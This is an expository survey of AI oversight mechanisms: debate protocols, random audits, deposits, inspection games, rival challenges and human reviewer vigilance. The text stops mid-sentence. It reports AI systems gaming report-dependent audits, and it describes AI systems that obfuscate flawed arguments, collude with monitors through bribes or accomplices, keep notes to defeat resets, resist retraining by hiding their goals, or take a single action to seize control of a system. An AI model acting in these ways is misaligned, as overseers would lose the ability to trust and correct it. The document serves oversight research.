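A debater can build an obfuscated argument for almost any false claim F. It picks a related claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply the false claim F, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds in total, there are 128 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

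Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, a debater could make such an argument for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were long, and two had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

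An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious but find it hard to justify that suspicion to a judge who hasn't. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some may have been easier to spot than they seemed. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong.

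### Prover-estimator debate

The best-known response, *prover-estimator debate*, removes the need to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between two models. The prover answers a question and breaks the answer into sub-claims. The estimator only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small starting reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
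2. The prover says whether the probability is too high or too low, and lists sub-claims that together settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A program draws answers to the sub-claims from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
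5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover's reward depends on the human's answer instead of a random draw.

The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the reward for exposing an error late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

In the prime-number example, the estimator assigns zero probability to the number being prime and a 1% probability to each of the 100 ranges being the only one that contains a factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. If the prover then picks a range and challenges the 99% probability of "no factor here" as too low, it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%. Its average gain is therefore zero, even though the estimator has not found the factor.

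### The theorem and the computing power it needs

The theorem has two parts. Suppose the debate has d rounds of sub-claims, the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim it raises, and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. If a prover is right on only a share P of questions, some estimator can hold its average reward to

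P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and one round of sub-claims, a prover that is always right earns at least 0.0625, and one that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0375 + η. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers, provided η is small.

The estimator needs a number of computing steps proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

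where q is the number of sub-claims per round and n is the length of the question. At each step it may consult the prover's strategy, so it must have access to what the prover knows. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the sub-claims, which is the main achievement, since under earlier rules the honest side might have had to factor a huge number. But the cost rises very fast with q. The part q × 2^(3q) is 1.2 billion for nine sub-claims and has more than 90 digits for 100, so a prover would have to split the question a few ways at a time over several rounds.

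The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

### Stability

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors in the sub-claims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. (A 2025 version of the paper defined this differently, and its main theorem contained an error that the 2026 version corrects.)

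Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To reverse the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, one wrong step reverses the conclusion. An error in one randomly chosen step changes each step's probability by 1%, so ρ is 100.

A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument. Suppose the overseer sets ρ to 4, and an honest prover presents a valid 100-step proof in one round. The estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false and that one step is wrong, but that it doesn't know which. The prover picks a step, the human confirms that the step is correct, and the estimator loses 0.01. It would have lost 0.0625 if it had been honest. To tell the same lie about the drug studies, the estimator would have to give some study a probability that is off by at least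 0.25, and the prover could collect that amount.

Critics object that the protocol doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. In the RSA-2048 example, the protocol rejects the false argument that the number is prime, but it can also reject the honest side's proof that the primality test works, because that proof is a chain of necessary steps too.

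Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and say that rejecting both is the safer error. They argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend on many imprecise human judgements all being right. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs and use the protocol for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence. For code, the prover might offer enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive. This is a reasonable answer for an overseer who mainly fears approving bad work, but they largely concede the critics' point and leave open how many important questions have stable arguments.

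### Training models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both roles on questions about long passages of text. Larger models stood in for the human judge. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

Neither role improved much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover hardly changed from its starting model and usually received a negative reward. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted from the question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

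Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that the small size of the models isn't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't settle whether they are right, because the largest model was far weaker than the leading models of 2026 and took four days to train for 120 iterations. The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation, since the debates were short and none of the test arguments had deliberately hidden flaws. It shows that training can fail well before obfuscation becomes an issue.

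### Choosing sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that does not use the estimator's probabilities. The prover states which sub-claims are true, and a challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, using the same number ρ. If ρ is above a preset limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more, and the debate continues from there.

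Suppose a prover falsely claims that most papers on a topic support a conclusion, and puts the share at two-thirds. At least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting must then be false entries, so checking one at random exposes a false entry at least 25% of the time. If the prover instead claims that 50 of 99 papers are supportive, a single false entry could be enough to create the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, so the prover loses under a limit of 4.

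Over d rounds, the challenger catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, that is 1 in 16, so 47 repetitions would catch a false answer about 95% of the time. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 9,801 human judgements. Li and colleagues prove that, on every question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

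Recursion payments would work badly here. Paying 0.05 in each of two rounds for a 1-in-16 chance of winning a prize of 1 loses 0.0375 on average, so the challenger would decline to pay even though it was doing what the overseer needed. The price would have to be below about 0.03 per round, and much lower in longer debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find the error with substantially fewer than ρ^d queries if the only way to learn about human judgements is to ask for them one at a time. That count includes the challenger's predictions of what a human would say, so a challenger with enough computing power can do nearly all the searching itself and leave a single judgement to the human.

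### One human judgement per debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a debate in which one model writes out every step of its work, including what it predicts a human would say wherever the work needs human judgement. The other model points to one step that it considers wrong, and a human checks that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is. For a task of T steps, the honest side needs computing time proportional to about T × log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

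In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other model objects, the overseer asks human raters whether they see a clear flaw. The first model wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

When people's answers vary like this, the number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how strongly errors can build up. If K is 2, a shift of 1 percentage point in the probabilities of people's answers changes the probability of the final result by less than 2 points. K is small for an average over many answers, but very large for a result that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because changing a single answer reverses that result.

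A constant number of judgements can still be large. The paper's version of the protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 judgements of the disputed step, or about 20 million when K is 1. The constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, and a practical system would presumably need far fewer judgements, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The method also requires a complete record that a person could check in principle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that can be impractical. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full record has a million steps. If the model expands only the step that its opponent disputes, it writes 2,000. But the opponent must know which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute, and the model may have filled them with claims that neither side can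 evaluate, which makes obfuscation possible again.

One proposed defence is for the opponent to make up a similar problem with a secret solution and give it to a fresh copy of the model. In the prime-number example, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. A wrong answer would show that the model can't solve such problems. The defence fails when nobody can easily make up a similar problem with a known solution, and the copy could also answer "I don't know".

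### About 20 bits for a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge has to read. They represent a task as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most

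log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the gate's number, and the other three bits are the gate's two inputs and its output. A million gates require 23 bits, and a trillion require 43.

The judge can't do much better. If a judge makes k yes-or-no queries, choosing each based on the answers so far, those queries can reach fewer than 2^k different places across all possible answers. The judge therefore needs about 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. Choosing queries at random saves at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

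These 23 bits count as one check against an overseer's verification budget, because 20 of them only specify where the judge should look. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the wrong gate. Real debaters can't always find it, which is why obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### What the counts leave out

The counts treat every query as equally easy. Comparing three bits takes a second, while deciding whether a study has a clear flaw might take an expert an hour. One such check can use more of the verification budget than 20 simple ones.

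They also assume that the human answers correctly. If a reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and the verdict depends on a single check, the verdict is wrong 20% of the time. Taking the majority view of five reviewers lowers this to about 6%, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Mistakes that people share are more dangerous, because a debater can look for them. Suppose a record has a million steps, and most people would misjudge the same 100. A dishonest debater can object to a correct step that people tend to reject, or hide its error in a wrong step that they tend to accept. Random checks would rarely land on one of these steps, but a debate may lead the judge to it. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate lists judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

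### Checking without an honest debater

Finally, all these debates need one side to argue for the truth, which an overseer can't count on if both sides are copies of a model with the same hidden aim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes methods that use a single untrusted model. They work for conclusions that would stay the same even if a share ε of the human judgements behind them changed. The number of judgements a person must make is proportional to 1/ε.

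The model commits to an answer for every judgement and proves that those answers lead to its conclusion. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the overseer can save work by checking only a random sample. Finding a wrong answer at least 95% of the time then takes 11 checks when ε is 25% and 299 when ε is 1%.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the computing needed for the proof by saving the model's state and restoring it after each question. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust an answer to fit them. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the overseer doesn't also reset. In a test with up to 67 million judgements, the method typically needed about 76 checks, although a small program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human. The overseer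 chooses these checks at random, so the model doesn't have to pay for them or know where its errors are.

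## Random audits and deposits

If the overseer reviews an agent's work only when the agent requests or bids for a review, the agent can avoid review by doing neither. Agent C would do this if it is hiding its errors. To check such agents, the overseer has to spend part of the verification budget on audits that no agent requested, and choose them in a way that no agent can predict or influence.

### Audits that ignore the agent's report

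When an agent's own report decides what the overseer audits, the agent has a reason to report less. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. To audit a rating, the overseer changes that part of the question a few times and measures how often the answer changes. The penalty is the square of the difference between the model's rating and the measured frequency.

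Suppose a part has a true influence of 0.5 and the overseer changes it three times. The measured share can't be exactly 0.5, so even an honest model loses 0.083 per audit on average. This does no harm if the audits are random, because a false report loses more. But if the overseer audits each part in proportion to its reported influence, a model that reports 0 for every part is never audited and loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a purely self-interested agent under this rule, and found that it would hide the influence of 37% of the parts. When the agent received a bonus for each part it reported, it exaggerated the influence of irrelevant parts instead.

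Spreading 10% of the audits evenly, regardless of what the agent reported, restored truthful reports for about 98% of the parts. The overseer needs to spread a larger share this way when audits are noisier. If every part had an influence of 0.5 and each audit made three changes per part, an agent that reported 0 for every part would lose 0.333 per audit, four times as much as an honest agent. The overseer would then have to assign more than a quarter of the audits without regard to the report. With ten changes per part, 10% would be enough.

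Five commercial models followed these incentives when given a table of the expected payoffs. They mostly hid influences when audits depended on the report and told the truth when audits did not. When given only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. An overseer may therefore see little gaming from current models at first, but training that rewards gaming could teach them to do it.

Audits triggered by suspicious activity have a similar weakness, since an agent can learn what sets them off. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Random audits also make it harder for agents to keep colluding in secret.

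### The inspection game

Game theorists study the timing of audits with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with few visits faces an inspectee who may break the rules. The original applications included arms control. In a small case of the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an agent submits work on two days and an overseer can check only one of them. The agent can cheat once. It gains 1 if it gets away with it and loses 1 if the overseer catches it, and the overseer's result is the reverse. The agent sees whether the overseer used the check on the first day. The table gives the agent's final result for each combination of first-day choices.

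| | Agent behaves on day one | Agent cheats on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks on day one | 1 | −1 |
| Overseer saves the check | 0 | 1 |

The top-left figure is 1 because the agent can cheat safely on the second day, when no check is left. The bottom-left figure is 0 because the overseer will certainly check on the second day, so the agent does not cheat.

The agent can exploit any predictable plan by waiting if the overseer always checks on the first day, or cheating at once if the overseer always saves the check. Suppose the overseer instead checks on the first day with probability p. Cheating at once then earns the agent (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and waiting earns it p. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the agent gains 1/3 on average whatever it does, instead of the 1 it could get against a predictable overseer.

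The agent still gains because it can see when the overseer has run out of checks. With one check over n days and a penalty of b times the gain, its average result is (n − 1)/(n + b). Over 20 days with a penalty of 19, this average is 0.49. If the overseer instead gives each day a separate 5% chance of a check, cheating earns 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 19 with probability 0.05, for an average of zero. Separate draws remove the safe period after the check, but they can exceed the budget. They average one check over 20 days and produce three or more about 8% of the time, so the overseer needs some spare reviewer time.

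Von Stengel proves that if penalties are proportional to the gains from cheating, the best schedule depends only on how many days and checks remain and on the size of the penalty. The overseer therefore doesn't have to know how often the agent has already cheated.

The overseer also benefits from committing to the odds of a check in advance. Suppose catching the agent still leaves the overseer with a loss of 0.5, perhaps because someone has to redo the work. If the overseer decides each day whether to check, the agent cheats on the first day with probability 2/3, and the overseer loses 0.67 on average. If the overseer commits to checking on the first day with probability just above 1/3, the agent does better to wait, and the average loss falls to about 0.33. The overseer should therefore announce the odds but keep the result of each random draw secret.

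### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the overseer audits each claim with probability q, and a false claim brings the agent a gain of g if there is no audit. If there is one, the agent gains nothing and forfeits a deposit S. A false claim then earns (1 − q)g − qS on average, so lying does not pay if

qS ≥ (1 − q)g

With an audit chance of q = 0.05 and g = 10, the deposit S must be at least 190. For a given deposit, the same condition gives a minimum audit chance of q = g/(g + S).

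| Deposit S (when g = 10) | Audit chance needed |
|---|---|
| 990 | 1% |
| 190 | 5% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

An overseer with 1,000 claims and 100 checks could audit at the 5% rate, using 50 checks and leaving 50 for requests. With deposits of 40, the audits would take 200 checks, twice the budget.

The agent needs a separate deposit for every claim. If a single deposit of 190 credits backed ten false claims, the agent would gain 95 credits on average from the unaudited ones. It would have a 40% chance of facing at least one audit, so it would lose 76 credits on average and still make a profit of 19. But separate deposits burden honest agents, since an agent with 20 claims awaiting a decision would have 3,800 credits tied up.

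Reviewers' mistakes raise the deposit further. If reviewers notice a false claim with probability d and wrongly reject a true one with probability φ, the condition becomes

q(d − φ)S ≥ (1 − qd)g

The overseer can estimate d by planting known errors. If d is 0.8 and φ is 0.05, the deposit rises from 190 to 256, and an honest agent loses 0.64 per claim on average. If φ is 0.2 instead, the deposit is 320 and the honest agent loses an average of 3.2 per claim, which could discourage it from making claims worth less than that.

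Claims that bring a larger gain need more frequent audits. Das, Yu and Zhang study this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) for programmes such as US disability and old-age benefits, where applicants must report assets below $2,000 and the agency can verify only some of them. In their model, dishonest applicants all make whichever false claim is most profitable after allowing for audits. If an AI agent gains 10 from a false claim about a routine change and 50 from one about a major change, and both carry a deposit of 190, the overseer should audit 5% of the routine claims and 21% of the major ones. Auditing 10% of each would waste audits on routine claims and still leave an average profit of 26 on a false claim about a major change.

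At exactly these rates, an agent does equally well by lying or being honest. Das and colleagues assume that agents break such ties in the worst way for the overseer, so the rates should be slightly higher.

Das and colleagues prove that collecting the reports first, and raising audit rates only if suspiciously many agents make valuable claims, gives an overseer no advantage over fixed audit rates. Their proof assumes, among other things, a population so large that no single report changes the overall pattern, so the result may not hold for a handful of agents.

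### What an AI can lose

A deposit deters only an agent that cares about keeping it. Besides credits, a deployed agent can lose its permissions or future work, but an agent that exists for a single task has no future work to lose. If such an agent can lose 20 credits and would gain 10 from a lie, the overseer has to audit a third of its claims to deter lying, or all of them if the agent has nothing to lose.

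An AI may also have more at stake than its deposit. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can change an AI's goals in response to its actions, which economic models of employees and contractors rarely allow for. An AI that knows this may want to avoid being changed, so the prospect of retraining might deter it more than any loss of credits. But that prospect would also give the AI a reason to hide its goals from reviewers.

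The deterrence condition stops being useful when the agent needs to succeed only once. If a single unnoticed action would give it lasting control of a system it values at a million credits, deterring it with a 5% chance of an audit would require a deposit of 19 million. Even if the overseer could collect that much, an agent that acted anyway would succeed 95% of the time. AISI raises a related problem with a well-known result about contracts. Under that result, paying an agent a fixed share of the outcome is best when the employer doesn't know everything the agent could do. The result assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer, and AISI doesn't want to assume that about AI.

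Random audits therefore suit work in which the overseer can tolerate finding errors late or never. If an action could do severe and irreversible damage, a person should check it before it takes effect. In studies of AI control, which test whether a system is safe to use even if its model is misaligned, humans typically review a small fixed share of outputs, and the measured safety depends on that share.

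### When the auditor needs a reason to audit

An overseer who delegates the audits to another AI has to motivate it too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two models in training, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to have an answer examined. In the balance between them,

audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / (its reward for a good verdict − its reward for a bad one)

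share of good answers = (auditor's reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Suppose the solver gains 1 point by misbehaving, and a bad verdict leaves it 5 points worse off than a good one. The auditor gains 4 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 1 for a false alarm. With these payoffs, the auditor examines 20% of the answers, and 60% of the answers are good. Doubling the solver's penalty to 10 cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. With the heavier penalty, fewer audits are enough to make the solver indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, and the auditor has no reason to do more. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 9 raises the share of good answers to 80%.

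Das and colleagues conclude the opposite about penalties, that larger ones can only help the overseer, because their overseer commits to the audit rates. An overseer who can keep such a commitment should use large deposits. If the overseer instead relies on an auditor that responds to rewards, it should focus more on what the auditor earns.

Agarwal and colleagues also note that the balance is unstable in training because each model keeps adjusting to the other. They tried changing the rewards as training progressed, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model in both roles. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but it stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with one of the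 fixed schemes. But the solver declined so often on that benchmark that it solved fewer problems overall. Each result also comes from a single training run.

For work that programs can't test, they propose sending a judge, who could be a human, every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it. An auditor that didn't flag errors, whether because it did too little checking or to protect the solver, could then no longer keep all of them from the judge.

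### How many audits reveal a problem

Deterrence depends on the chance of auditing a particular claim. An overseer who wants to know whether something is going wrong in general needs a different calculation. If a share f of all items would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used this formula to plan audits of people instead of AI agents. They worry that researchers at AI companies no longer understand the work their agents produce. Under their proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. If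 they didn't understand the work well enough, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they did.

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the items would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. The table gives the number of audits needed for three levels of confidence. The first three rows are from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formula.

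| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

These numbers are adequate for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is the proposal's purpose, but not for catching a rare disaster. If one of 10,000 outputs is dangerous, 459 random audits have a 4.6% chance of including it.

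The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If they recognise 80% of failures, f falls from 25% to 20%, and 99% confidence takes 21 audits. Shared causes of failure matter more. Suppose a quarter of the teams fail on everything they do and the rest never fail. Seventeen audits find a failure 99% of the time if each covers a different team, but only 68% of the time if they cover just four teams. An overseer auditing AI agents should spread the audits across models and types of task, because copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way.

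When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some items to audit by warning signs, such as little evidence that anyone reviewed the work. If 5% of all items fail but 20% of those with warning signs do, 17 audits of items with warning signs would find at least one failure 98% of the time, compared with 58% with random selection. They would still choose some items at random and report those results separately, because only the random ones show whether understanding is getting better or worse. Auditors could skip an item chosen by warning signs if it turned out to matter little, but not one chosen at random.

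Surprise matters here too. The people responsible for the work would learn of an audit only after the auditors had prepared, and too late to study it before the meeting. AI agents could prepare in minutes, so an overseer should save their outputs and records before telling them about an audit.

No company has tried the proposal yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it, and that competition could push companies to weaken the standard.

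### Letting rivals challenge a claim

The overseer can also leave the search for errors to other agents. In *Operator*, a 2025 protocol for claims backed by deposits, Shi and Joo describe how this could work:

1. An agent posts a deposit, does the task and publishes its result with supporting evidence.
2. For a limited time, any other agent can challenge the result by presenting evidence of an error, and may have to post a deposit of its own.
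3. If nobody does, the result stands and the first agent gets its deposit back.
4. If somebody does, a verifier decides who is right, and the loser forfeits its deposit.
5. Others can challenge the verifier's ruling in the same way, and the verifier has a deposit at stake too.

If the verifier is a human, undisputed claims take none of their time. A challenge is worthwhile if the challenger could win a deposit larger than F/P, where F is the cost of making the challenge and P is the chance that the result is wrong. If F is 8 and P is 10%, the deposit must be more than 80.

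Shi and Joo conclude that honesty is then the only rational choice, but this is too strong. If deposits deterred every error, P would be zero and nobody would check, so it would be safe to cheat again. As in the inspection game, some cheating persists. With a deposit of 190 and a cost of 8, challenging breaks even when 8/190, or about 4%, of results are wrong, so rivals have no reason to challenge once the error rate falls below that. Shi and Joo recognise that rivals may ignore results that seem unlikely to be wrong, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit. These would in effect be random audits by AI, with a human needed only when an audit found something.

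Another weakness is that, if challenging is free, a rival can dispute good work to delay a competitor or keep the reviewers busy. In the running example, a challenger's deposit of 20 would pay for the wasted check. But it would also discourage a rival with an honest suspicion it can't confirm beforehand, because the rival would need at least a 13% chance of being right to break even, instead of 4%.

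Collusion is harder to prevent. An agent caught making a false claim would lose its deposit of 190 and its gain of 10, so it would pay a rival up to 200 not to challenge the claim. If a successful challenger wins the whole deposit, the rival will refuse any bribe below 190, so only a bribe between 190 and 200 would work. But the agent can then have an accomplice challenge the claim first, win the deposit and hand it back. If the overseer keeps half the deposit, the accomplice can return only 95, but a rival would then accept any bribe above 95.

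Copies of one model might protect each other without being paid to, or miss the same errors, as they might in an auction. Shi and Joo require verifiers to be diverse and independent for a similar reason. AISI's open questions include collusion between agents and their monitors, and what exactly independence means. Shi and Joo report no experiments, so it is unclear how often AI rivals would find real errors. An overseer who uses challenges should still do some random audits, which don't depend on a rival's willingness to raise a challenge.

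### Spot checks and agreement between reviewers

If AI reviewers do most of the checking, the overseer could reward them for agreeing with each other and check only a few of their verdicts. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that rewarding agreement can increase the human time needed, even though every pair of verdicts provides some evidence.

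Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can make the effort to read an essay carefully, or judge it by something obvious, such as its length. If all the students go by length, they agree with each other and collect the reward without reading anything. *Peer-prediction* schemes use more elaborate rules for rewarding agreement, such as giving smaller rewards for agreement that would be likely by chance. Gao and colleagues prove that no such scheme can guarantee that careful grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone if it uses only the students' reports, without prior information about how their judgements are distributed. Agreement about quality can't be distinguished from agreement about length using the reports alone.

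Spot checks by a trusted grader can solve the problem. Suppose a careful student earns 10 points on average from a spot check and a lazy one earns 4, careful reading takes effort worth 1.5 points, and students get a fixed reward for essays that nobody checks. Reading carefully is then worth the effort if the chance of a spot check is at least 1.5/(10 − 4) = 25%, whatever the other students do.

Suppose instead that the unchecked essays earn a reward for agreement. Students who go by length always agree and get 10 points, while careful readers sometimes differ and average 8. Careful reading then leaves everyone better off than going by length only if the chance of a spot check is at least 44%. The overseer needs more spot checks because the agreement reward makes going by length more attractive. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, none of the general-purpose schemes they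 examined needs fewer spot checks than the fixed reward. They had already used spot checks with a fixed reward in a large class over three years and found that this approach worked well.

An overseer should reward AI reviewers for matching the human verdict in random spot checks, not for matching each other, because reviewers can agree by relying on obvious features such as an answer's length, format or confident tone. Copies of one model would probably choose the same features. Disagreement between reviewers can still help the overseer decide which answers to check. Gao and colleagues assumed that the chance of a spot check doesn't depend on the reviewers' reports, but they suggest that letting it depend on them might catch lazy agreement with fewer checks. The overseer would still need some random checks, because reviewers that all make the same mistake don't disagree.

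## Keeping human reviewers careful

Every rule so far treats d, the chance that a reviewer notices an error, as fixed. In practice, d depends on how much the reviewer has already read, what the request interrupted, and how often the work contains errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The better an automatic system works, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is badly prepared when the system fails.

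### How often people miss errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test. In each of 1,053 sessions, a paid tester using the company's coding agent saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, or about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts. But its ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those are probably harmless.

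If d is 5% rather than 80%, the gross value of checking agent C's work drops from 240 to 15. That is less than the value of the human time the check takes, which is 20, and the other three checks are worth even less.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for signals miss a larger share of them when the signals are rarer and when they watch for longer. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, so their results combine the effects of rarity and time spent watching.

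Permission prompts also interrupt whatever the user is doing. The position paper advises letting an agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the related changes together. Consistent with this advice, Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. The gap doesn't measure the effect of interruptions, though, because users may reject some plans as a matter of taste.

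Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote rules about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. They chose "ask" for most rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. Yan recruited some of the second group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

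Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. An overseer therefore shouldn't estimate an agent's error rate from how often users approve its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

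### Reviewers who rely on the AI

Reviewers can also trust an AI for too long after it gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

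One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, which the position paper also recommends. In the final stage, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study was small and tested a single skill, but it suggests that making people think first doesn't help if they can't recognise the error.

There is less evidence that reviewers lose skills. The position paper cites a 2025 observational study of possible skill loss among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study followed people who supervise agents. The paper recommends breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, all of which take hours from the verification budget.

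### Why paying for accuracy fails

An overseer could pay reviewers for correct results to encourage careful work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this gets more expensive as the AI improves.

Suppose a reviewer sees an AI's answer and either corrects it or passes it on. The answer is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If each correct result earns R, the reviewer receives on average

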